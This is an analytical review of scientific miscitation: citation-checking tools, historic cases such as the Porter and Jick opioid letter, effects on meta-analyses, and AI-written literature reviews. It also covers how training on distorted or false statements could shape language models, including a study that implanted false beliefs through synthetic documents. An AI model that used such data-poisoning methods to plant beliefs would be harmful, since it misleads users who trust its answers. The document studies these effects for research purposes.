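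The appendices don't fill this gap. One reports how BibAgent's accuracy on paywalled sources changes with the number of citing papers that make the same claim. Accuracy levels off at six, which is why the minimum is six. Li and colleagues describe BibAgent's verdicts above this threshold as having high "precision", but every citation in the test set is wrong, so precision is always 100%. They measured how often BibAgent chose "miscitation" over "supported" when it gave a verdict. More citing papers could make it better at recognising errors or more likely to answer "miscitation" whether or not a citation is wrong, and this test can't distinguish the two.

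False alarms would have been easy to measure, because each entry in MisciteBench includes a corrected sentence that the experts had checked. Running BibAgent on these 6,350 sentences would have given a first estimate of its specificity. A test set that includes correct citations, such as *SciCiteVal*, would also work.

The tests also leave out much of the work of checking a whole paper. They supply the citing sentence and identify its source, so errors in transcribing the paper, linking the reference or finding the source can't lower the scores.

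### Cost and privacy

BibAgent used 45% to 79% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that companies charge for when people use their models, than putting the whole source in one prompt. Li and colleagues don't convert this into a price. At the 1.1 cents per citation estimated by He and colleagues, checking a paper with 60 cited claims would cost about 66 cents.

BibAgent might cost more than that on real papers. If a paper's sources were available only as PDFs, GPT-4o would have to transcribe them too. Fifty sources of 15 pages each would mean transcribing 750 pages, and BibAgent would need at least six more papers for each paywalled source.

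Samsonau's program, sciwrite-lint, runs its language model entirely on the user's own computer. It uses Qwen3 8B, a small model with public weights, and needs a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory. For a typical paper with 50 references, it makes about 800 calls to the model and takes up to 30 minutes. After a revision, it can reuse earlier results and finish in a few minutes. It has no charge per citation and sends only details of the references to the databases it consults.

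According to Samsonau, NeurIPS, ICML and ACL prohibit reviewers from uploading submissions to cloud AI services. BibAgent, as described, sends every page of a PDF to GPT-4o, so a reviewer who ran it on a submission would break that rule.

The support check in sciwrite-lint is simpler than BibAgent's. It finds the sections of the source most similar to the claim and asks the model whether they support it. If the answer is no, the model picks out the relevant sentences, the program confirms that they occur in the source, and the model judges the claim again. The program doesn't infer what a paywalled paper says, but users can add their own PDF copies. For authors with library access, this is better than relying on other papers that cite the source.

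Samsonau's program also checks the cited papers themselves. It looks for retractions and internal contradictions, and tests whether the works in each cited paper's reference list exist. Unlike BibAgent, it can therefore flag a retracted source even when the citing sentence describes that source accurately.

Samsonau suggests that small models may be better suited to checking papers than large ones, because a large model could reject a new finding that contradicts what it has already learned. BibAgent's results give this idea little support. When models read the whole source, Qwen3 VL 8B diagnosed 54.8% of the miscitations and the much larger Qwen3-235B diagnosed 86.4%. With BibAgent, they diagnosed 80.2% and 95.5%, so good retrieval makes up for much of a small model's weakness. However, the test included no correct citations, so it can't show whether large models wrongly reject surprising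 but accurate claims, as the hypothesis predicts.

*Citation / Claim Audit Kit* has the simplest design. It is a single file of about 300 lines of code that relies on a language model's memory of the cited work, and the model is supposed to return "unavailable" if it has none. The screening for MisciteBench shows the weakness of this approach. In each of 254 fields, Li and colleagues found a recent paper from a leading journal about which no model on their panel could answer any of ten detailed questions.

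### False alarms in sciwrite-lint

Samsonau reports a false-alarm figure from real papers, which the BibAgent paper does not. Samsonau's program ran on 30 papers from arXiv and bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and completed 27 of them. It produced 1,755 warnings, about 65 per paper. Claude Sonnet then judged up to 20 of the most important warnings for each paper, 379 in total, and rated 14% correct, 60% false and 26% uncertain.

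About 14% of the warnings were clearly right, so an author would have to read about seven to find one. That figure is uncertain because another language model made the judgments. Most of the warnings weren't about whether a source supports a claim. In 1,334 cases the program couldn't find a reference, and in another 258 the details of a reference didn't match, which leaves 163 warnings of all other kinds. Samsonau has since replaced the simple title search that caused most of the false alarms, but gives no new rate.

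The paper's headline recall of 98.5% doesn't apply to miscitations either. Samsonau inserted 68 broken links within the papers, such as a citation command with no matching entry in the reference list, and the program found 67. A program can find such errors without a language model. The paper gives no separate recall or false-alarm rate for the support check.

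## Effects on literature reviews and meta-analyses

The more damage an unnoticed miscitation does, the more false alarms are worth checking. This damage is hard to see in a single paper, but in two medical cases researchers traced a claim through hundreds of papers that repeated it.

### A letter about hospital patients

Porter and Jick's 1980 letter on opioids is five sentences long. They looked at the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction is rare in such patients. The letter doesn't explain how they looked for addiction or cover people who take opioids at home for months.

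*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) found 608 papers that had cited the 1980 letter by March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each paper described it. Of the 608 papers, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that patients who take opioids rarely become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. By comparison, 11 other letters from the same journal and period had a median of 11 citations.

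At least 322 of the 608 papers (53%) must have said that addiction was rare without mentioning that the letter was about hospital patients, though Leung and colleagues don't report the exact number. Those papers left readers to assume that the finding applied to patients in general. The 439 papers that said addiction was rare are not all miscitations, because an author who limited the claim to hospital patients would have described the letter correctly.

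Some authors went much further. Consumerist's *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity* (2017) quotes a 1999 nursing journal article stating that pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction". CBS News quotes another author, who described the letter as "studies" suggesting that addiction rarely develops in people with painful conditions.

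Citations of the letter rose sharply after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came onto the market in 1995. Leung and colleagues believe that the miscitations contributed to the opioid crisis by making doctors less worried about addiction. Their citation counts can't establish this, because they don't measure what doctors read or prescribed. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care. They see its use as typical of how drug companies and others exerted their influence.

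Scientific papers did reach doctors in other ways. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* describes medical courses, partly funded by opioid manufacturers, that cited papers on opioid safety. Official guidelines and consensus statements also cited such papers. A doctor who followed a guideline could therefore act on a miscitation without seeing the paper that contained it.

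### How a hypothesis about muscle disease became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected the statements of this belief in English-language papers indexed in PubMed, along with the citations attached to them, and built a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

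Ten of these papers contained the main original data on the question. Four supported the belief, but they all came from one laboratory and did not report how many fibres were affected. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. No fibres were affected in 28 patients, and at most five were affected in each of the other 7, out of the thousands in a typical biopsy. Two of the remaining three papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

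Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Greenberg calls this citation bias, and he found several other distortions.

| Distortion | What the citing authors did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored contrary data | Six critical papers received 6% of the citations |
| Amplification | Cited papers that contain no data on the claim | Four reviews by one research group lie on 95% of all citation paths |
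| Diversion | Changed the meaning of what they cited | Three papers cited largely negative results as confirmation |
| Transmutation | Cited a hypothesis as a fact | "May represent early changes" became "precedes" |
| Dead end | Cited a paper that doesn't address the claim | 9 of 37 citations for one part of the belief |

The hypothesis came to be presented as fact through transmutation. One of the original papers suggested that certain deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that such deposits appear before the fibres show other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that mentioned this order of events as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Some researchers stated it as fact in grant applications to justify their experiments. Greenberg requested 27 funded applications from the US National Institutes of Health and received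 nine, of which eight contained citation bias or invented facts.

The diversion started with a paper on five patients. Three had none of the protein or its precursor, and the other two had only a few affected fibres. Three later papers cited these results as confirming the belief, and within ten years those citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

The three miscitations account for 7,848 supportive paths in Greenberg's network, under 4% of the total, so the belief would have looked almost as well supported without them. A path is any chain of citations from one paper to another, so the number of paths grows much faster than the number of papers. If a review cites 4 papers and 10 later papers cite the review, there are 14 citations but 54 paths: the 14 single steps and 40 two-step chains. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in the network grew sevenfold, while supportive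 paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553.

Neglecting contrary data mattered more. Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also cited the papers critical of it that were then available. In that network, five of the six neglected papers became authorities, by a measure similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages.

A support check could have caught the last three distortions in the table, because in those cases the source does not support the citing sentence. It would have passed an accurate citation of a supportive paper, even if the citing paper omitted six papers that disagree, and a citation of a review that repeats the claim.

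Greenberg did not test whether the belief is true. He classified the statements mostly by himself, and a second researcher checked 17% of the papers. But the basic pattern doesn't depend on fine judgements, since anyone can count the citations to the ten papers.

In pain medicine, the idea of "pseudoaddiction" also spread with little data behind it. It holds that patients who seem addicted to opioids may really be seeking relief from undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found that 224 articles had discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 of these added to it or questioned it, and none of the 18 tested it empirically.

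### What narrative reviews pass on

A narrative review summarises a literature in prose, without a fixed procedure for finding or weighing studies. Because it covers many papers, its writers may be tempted to take the description of a source from another paper's citing sentence. If that sentence is wrong, the review will repeat the error.

*Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a paper from an intermediary but cite only the original. Readers usually can't tell, because the reference lists look exactly like those of authors who read the original. Chen and colleagues' telephone effect suggests that the description becomes slightly less faithful as it passes through the intermediary.

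An error in a review also spreads further than one in an ordinary paper, because other authors cite the review instead of the original studies. One review in Greenberg's network lies on 63% of all citation paths, compared with about 2% for a randomly chosen paper.

Batch normalization may be a parallel case in machine learning. A survey that copied the usual explanation, internal covariate shift, from a recent tutorial would correctly report what the 2015 paper proposed, but that explanation of why the method works is probably wrong. Correcting this might not change the survey's practical advice, because the method helps with training either way. The example therefore doesn't show that rereading the original papers would overturn a machine learning survey's conclusions. İlter's corrected audit of AI surveys doesn't settle this either, because it tested only whether the cited works exist.

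### Why meta-analyses are better protected

A meta-analysis combines numbers from each original study, so what other people have written about a study doesn't affect its numbers. A meta-analyst who searched PubMed for data on β amyloid in myositis could have found all ten of the original papers, as Greenberg did, and would have had to include the results that other authors ignored.

Miscitations can still get in if the authors copy a number from an earlier review instead of the original study. The effect is easy to calculate when all studies have equal weight. If a share *q* of the studies is entered with an average distortion of *d*, then

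pooled mean = true mean + *qd*

Suppose a meta-analysis combines 20 studies and enters effects that are 0.2 too large for 3 of them. Then *q* is 3/20 = 0.15, and the pooled mean rises by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.

An error of 0.03 hardly matters if the correct pooled estimate is 0.50. But suppose the correct estimate is 0.03, and each of the 20 studies has a standard error of 0.1. The pooled standard error is 0.1/√20, or about 0.022, so the correct 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07. With the three distorted numbers, the estimate is 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10. The meta-analysis would report a small positive effect, even though the correct interval includes zero.

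Most meta-analyses give larger studies more weight. In these, *q* is the distorted studies' share of the total weight, not of the number of studies. If the three studies had 40% of the weight, the pooled mean would rise by 0.08. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, since *d* is an average. Miscitations may cancel less, because authors tend to misread sources in favour of what they already believe. All three diverted citations in Greenberg's network favoured the popular view.

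A meta-analysis is more vulnerable to errors in the choice of studies than to errors in the numbers taken from them. Suppose 12 of 20 studies found an effect of 0.2 and 8 found none, so the mean across all 20 is 0.12. If the search misses 6 of the 8 studies that found no effect, the mean of the remaining 14 is 0.17. This error of 0.05 is larger than the one from the three distorted numbers, even though every number in the meta-analysis is correct.

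Authors who find studies through other papers' reference lists can easily miss contrary results, because these may get few citations. Relying on memory is no safer. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a psychologist admits to regularly citing three twin studies in talks on language disorders while forgetting a fourth with very different results. The psychologist knew the fourth study well and had worked with its authors, but noticed the omission only after checking the literature for a review. A systematic search, with search terms and inclusion rules set in advance, guards against this kind of error.

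Meta-analysts also rely on other people's work for background assumptions, such as a conversion factor or a missing standard deviation. For example, the error rate of 14.5% in Mogull's review of quotation errors depends on the ratio of 1.66 quotations per reference that he applied to ten of the 15 studies. If he had taken the ratio from a paper that misquoted it as 2.0, the result would have been 12.7%, and rereading the 15 studies would not have exposed the mistake.

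### Reviews written by AI

A language model that writes a review can make the same errors as a human author. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI tools with a published review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. All the articles were found by searching for the exact phrase, and the review classified 18 as discussing the plume substantially and 84 as only mentioning it in passing.

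In July and August 2026, five tools first searched for the 102 articles. The best found 42, and together they found 57. They found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Limited access explains much of the shortfall. When the researchers signed in to a university library, the coding agent Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Someone who used one of these tools without a library login to choose studies for a meta-analysis would miss most of them, and the missing ones would not be a random sample.

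Three tools then recorded what each of the 102 articles contained, and had to give a supporting quotation for each article. The next table compares their answers with the published review's database.

| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles recognised (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions wrongly called substantial (of 84) | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
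| Quotations that match the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Articles with a prefrontal trough recognised (of 7) | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Other articles wrongly said to describe one | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Codex gave quotations for 100 of the 102 articles, all of them accurate, but still misjudged most of the passing mentions. A review based on its records would report that 84 articles discuss the plume in depth, when only 18 do. Checking the quotations, which a simple program can do, would not reveal the problem.

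Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis of the literature with a source and page number for every claim. Two experts rated the texts without knowing which tool had written which. Average accuracy ratings were between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5, and the experts considered the texts largely accurate but not very insightful. NotebookLM used only two direct quotations. It gave the wrong page for one and attributed the other, a sentence from a referee's comment on a manuscript, to the published article. It also claimed "absolute consensus" on one point, despite instructions not to claim a consensus that the sources don't demonstrate.

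One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air. In the 1968 paper that first described it, the plume is warm, *dry* air above a moist layer, but several of the 102 articles make the same mistake as the synthesis. If the synthesis cited one of those articles, a check of whether the source supports the claim would find no problem, and a reader would need to know the original definition to catch the error.

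Al Kalbani and colleagues tested one topic, running each tool once, and their two experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time. They don't report what share of the statements in the syntheses were unsupported. Instead, they cite an earlier study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that across seven language models, 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

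The figures for responses are higher because one unsupported statement makes a whole response fail. If each statement had a 30% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, 66% of responses with three statements would contain at least one unsupported statement. The reported figures are for older models, and the newer tools were given all their sources.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured miscitations by three newer models with public weights, which used ten search tools to find sources for their answers to open questions in biomedicine. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, about 35 (0.7%) were fabricated. A language model then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged that 15.9% of the citations were to a paper that did not support the claim, or about 20 for every fabricated one. In one case, a model correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective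 but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

The rate is uncertain because it depends on who judges. It was 10.6% when a second language model judged the citations. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, and their judgments agreed only modestly with the models'. But the first judge rated another 46.7% of citations as only partially supported, and a stricter rule would count some of those as errors. The rates also differed between the models that wrote the answers: 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although the last figure comes from only 97 citations.

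Jeong also had a language model write reference answers to help with grading. Nearly all the citations in these answers were to real papers, but about 74% of the papers did not support the claims they were cited for, so he did not use the citations as a standard for the other models. A person who took the answers for a reliable review might not have noticed the mismatch, because the links all worked.

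### Miscitations that change nothing

Most miscitations arguably do no harm. Roughly half of all citations only give background, and describing an earlier study badly in the introduction doesn't make a paper's experiments wrong. Liu and colleagues' results, for example, don't depend on their misleading reference to Fanelli. A miscited claim may also be true, as in the vaccine example, or have other support. Jeong looked at answers that contained a wrong citation but still passed a check for real supporting evidence. Of these, 73% also cited at least one paper that did support a claim, though possibly a different claim in the same answer.

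Baethge's earlier audit is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since nearly all the wrong quotations it found had some importance for the citing paper's message. But a paper can misquote an important source and still reach the right conclusion, especially if it cites several others for the same point.

The harm from a citation error also depends on who uses the citing sentence next. In many of the 608 papers that cited Porter and Jick, the letter was probably one background reference among dozens, and correcting the citation would not have changed the paper's own findings. Doctors and guideline writers could still have concluded from those introductions that opioids are safe. Sarol and colleagues consider quotation errors more harmful than wrong reference details because people rarely notice quotation errors, which can then distort the evidence that others rely on.

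Most miscitations probably don't change the conclusions of the paper they are in. A small share likely cause most of the harm, mainly those that reviews repeat and those that supply a number or an assumption for later work. An author with time to check only a few citations against their sources should start with those two kinds. Auditors could test this reasoning by recording, for each miscitation, whether the paper's conclusion would hold without it and whether later papers repeat the error.

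## Effects on models trained on scientific papers

Researchers also use citing sentences to train models. Sometimes the model is trained to predict which source the author cited, so a wrong citation gives it an incorrect training example.

### Citations as labels

*AttriCite* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to identify which paper a passage cites. The model receives a passage with its citation removed, searches Semantic Scholar, and must choose a paper within five steps. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the paper originally cited and 0 for any other. Training on 350 passages from 2024 conference papers raised the share of passages for which it chose the cited paper from 49.4% to 59.8%, measured on 299 passages from 2025 papers.

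Reviewers checked 100 of the test passages, 20 from each of five AI conferences, and recorded how the cited paper related to the claim.

| Relation of the source to the claim | Passages |
|---|---|
| Direct support | 68 |
| Partial support | 5 |
| Background | 20 |
| Related topic only | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 |

These verdicts did not change the labels, so a model gets the same score whether it finds a source that directly supports the claim or one that is only related to it. In 15 passages, the reviewers also saw another paper that could reasonably fit, but a model that chose it would score 0.

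The table doesn't give a miscitation rate for machine learning. Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if a search using its words returned the cited paper in the top 20 results, which would remove most citations of unrelated work. The reviewers also compared each passage with the cited paper's database record, and the described procedure doesn't include reading the paper itself.

The training method determines which miscitations do harm. The model makes eight attempts at each passage, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a passage cites paper B for a result that is really in paper A. One attempt chooses B and gets a reward of 1. Two choose A and five choose other papers, and all seven get 0, so the average is 0.125. The attempt that chose B is 0.875 above the average and the others are below it, so training makes the model more likely to choose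 B and less likely to choose A, the correct source.

If no attempt chooses B, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the passage. The model would hardly ever guess an absurd miscitation, so such an error is nearly harmless. The model can learn from a plausible miscitation, such as a citation of a paper on the right topic that doesn't contain the result.

The test can't reveal this damage, because its labels also come from authors' citations. One test passage credits FlashAttention, a method for speeding up Transformers, with using less memory. The passage cites the paper on the method's second version, so the model scored 0 for choosing the original paper, whose title describes the method as "memory-efficient". Choi and colleagues consider the model's choice a genuine error, but the original paper is arguably the better source for the claim.

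A support check could remove many of the bad labels before training. Checking all 350 training passages would cost about $4 at the price estimated by He and colleagues.

*Echoes of Citations* uses citing sentences to find a paper's main claims. Tan, Tandon and colleagues (2026) had a language model list candidate claims from each paper's full text, then rate from 0 to 10 how well each claim matched the sentences in which other papers cite that paper. Claims that scored at least 7 became training examples. Because these claims come from the paper itself, a distorted citing sentence can affect which ones count as important, but it can't easily introduce a claim that the paper never made.

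The evaluation is less well protected against inaccurate citations. One of its two measures is the share of citing sentences that match an extracted claim, so a model loses points for leaving out a claim that appears in a citing sentence but not in the cited paper. Precise claims can also count as mistakes. Of 100 extracted claims without a strong match, about 30 contained specific numbers that the citing sentences tended to omit. Tan and colleagues avoided this reliance on citing sentences in a smaller test on 20 biology papers, for which experts wrote the correct claims. The trained model still did better than the untrained one, with a precision of 0.58 compared with 0.51.

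### How a general model could learn a miscitation

General language models learn from papers, along with much other text, by predicting the next word. The argument that miscitations mislead them has four steps:

1. Many papers repeat a distorted version of a finding, while the original paper appears once.
2. A model recalls best what appears most often in its training data.
3. When two versions conflict, training favours the more common one.
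4. The model then gives the distorted version when someone asks about the finding.

The first step holds for some famous cases, such as Porter and Jick's letter on opioids, but it probably fails for most papers. If one citing sentence in six is wrong, as in medicine, the accurate version is more common. The distorted version can become more common only if authors copy it from each other or make the same mistake independently.

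A model may also be unable to tell which source a claim cites. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked at 3,001 papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found a reference list in only 3. A model trained on the rest can't learn what reference 7 is when a claim is followed by "[7]". It could still learn from the miscitations of Porter and Jick that addiction is rare, but a true claim with the wrong number after it would do no harm. Citations that give the author's name and the year provide more information about the source.

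*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. Models also seem to know highly cited papers best. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to fill in missing citations in 166 machine learning papers from memory. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. Copied errors have had the most opportunity to accumulate around such highly cited papers.

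### Training on false statements

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that came with both correct and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, which made up half of the data. When every error followed the same false rule, the models showed no preference for the correct solutions in nearly every setup. This suggests that independent misreadings of a paper would do less damage than one misreading that authors copy from each other.

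*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) trained existing models further on statements about 52 simple facts. Some of the statements were false, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. The table compares the two experiments, using Krestnikov's results for the single false rule.

| Share of statements that are false | Krestnikov: model prefers the false solution | Churina and colleagues: model gives the false answer |
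|---|---|---|
| 10% | not tested | 5–9% |
| 50% | about half the time | 27–33% |
| 60% | 72% | not tested |
| 80% | 90% | not tested |
| 90–100% | not tested | over 55% |

The rates in the last column are probably lower because those models already knew the facts. Churina and colleagues state in their abstract that over 55% of answers flip when 50–100% of the statements are false, but their results show this only when at least 90% are false, so a citation based on the abstract would overstate the effect.

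In both experiments, false statements made up a large share of the training text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to change one belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model typically began to accept the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Plausible claims needed fewer documents than absurd ones.

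Miscitations rarely reach that volume. If each of the 439 papers that cited the opioid letter as evidence that addiction is rare used 50 tokens on the claim, the total would be about 22,000 tokens, or 2% of the lower figure. The comparison is rough, since Slocum and colleagues often had to overwrite something the model had already learned, and a model may learn a claim about an obscure paper more easily. A famous claim also spreads through news stories and guidelines that don't cite a source.

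Slocum and colleagues found no difference when they attributed the false claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. All their documents agreed with each other, so this doesn't show whether a model would favor an original paper over a conflicting remark in another one.

Corrections often don't reach the training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. In over 80% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted.

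Gracia also asked five models about 59 passages of European law that officials had corrected after publication. When the models committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. But a model trained on legal texts containing the errors was no more likely to give them than the model it was built from, so the study doesn't show that the training data caused the wrong answers. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the study's measuring tool, and another AI model made nearly all the judgements.

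### Overgeneralization in summaries

Models produce the kind of distortion predicted in the fourth step. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases, and most of the models overgeneralized even when prompted for accuracy.

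These models were given the source, so they were not recalling a false version from training. They may have learned from authors and journalists to drop qualifications, but a summary also has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to omit.

Newer models can often recognise their own exaggerations. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied a research question, and their answers often exaggerated how much of the question a cited paper had covered. When the same models checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A fixed false belief about the paper therefore can't explain most of these mistakes.

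### An experiment with matched training sets

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on miscitations. Krestnikov's wrong solutions and the false statements used by Churina and colleagues don't misreport a source that is also in the training data. Slocum and colleagues used whole documents devoted to one false claim, whereas a miscitation is usually a sentence in a paper about something else. The studies of summaries and research questions measure what models write, without changing the models' training data.

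A direct test could work as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 papers too new for the model to have seen, and include the full text of each one once.
2. Write 100 passages citing each paper, in a faithful and a distorted version. The two versions should differ only in the claim, for example by omitting that all the patients were in hospital.
3. Train copies of the same model on sets in which 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the passages are distorted.
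4. Ask each model what the papers found, first from memory and then with the paper supplied.

If 20% of the answers were wrong after faithful training and 25% after distorted training, the five-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points. At 200 tokens per passage, each version would need 20 million tokens, which Slocum and colleagues could generate for about $80.

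Two variations would test the weak points in the argument. The distorted passages about a paper would all contain the same error in one variation and different errors in the other. If Krestnikov's result carries over, the shared error should do more damage. Training some models without the full papers would show how much the originals protect against the errors.

### Why the effect may be small

Training data often includes the original papers too. A full paper usually states its main finding several times, with its conditions, and other researchers may have published rebuttals. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested models on popular beliefs, such as that lie detectors work. The models had probably encountered both the myths and the rebuttals in training, and their answers agreed with the myths less than people's do. This is evidence that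 a model's answers don't simply follow whichever claim is repeated most. But psychologists have written whole books against these myths, while most miscitations have no published rebuttal.

Models can also look up the source when they answer. In Gracia's study, models given both versions of a legal passage chose the corrected one only 53% of the time. With dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it 99–100% of the time.

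Looking up the source helps less if the model finds only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models usually prefer credible sources, but repeating a claim in the prompt can reverse that preference, so a search that returns one original paper and ten papers misquoting it could also mislead the model.

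Models may distort findings more by rewriting them than by learning miscitations from papers. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Another language model made these judgements, and it agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did.

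Repeated rewriting can make this worse. One model had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that errors also build up when models translate a text repeatedly, though careful prompts reduce them.

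It isn't clear that people preserve the certainty of findings better than models do. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reporting findings in the media made about 30% of them more certain or otherwise inflated them. If models raise certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lower it, the paraphrasing results imply that they raise it in roughly 22% to 43% of cases. The human figure falls within that range. Chen and colleagues found only a small loss of fidelity when authors cited an intermediary, but their score measures similarity rather than certainty. A fair comparison would pass the same findings through a chain of authors and a chain of models, then have the same raters judge both.
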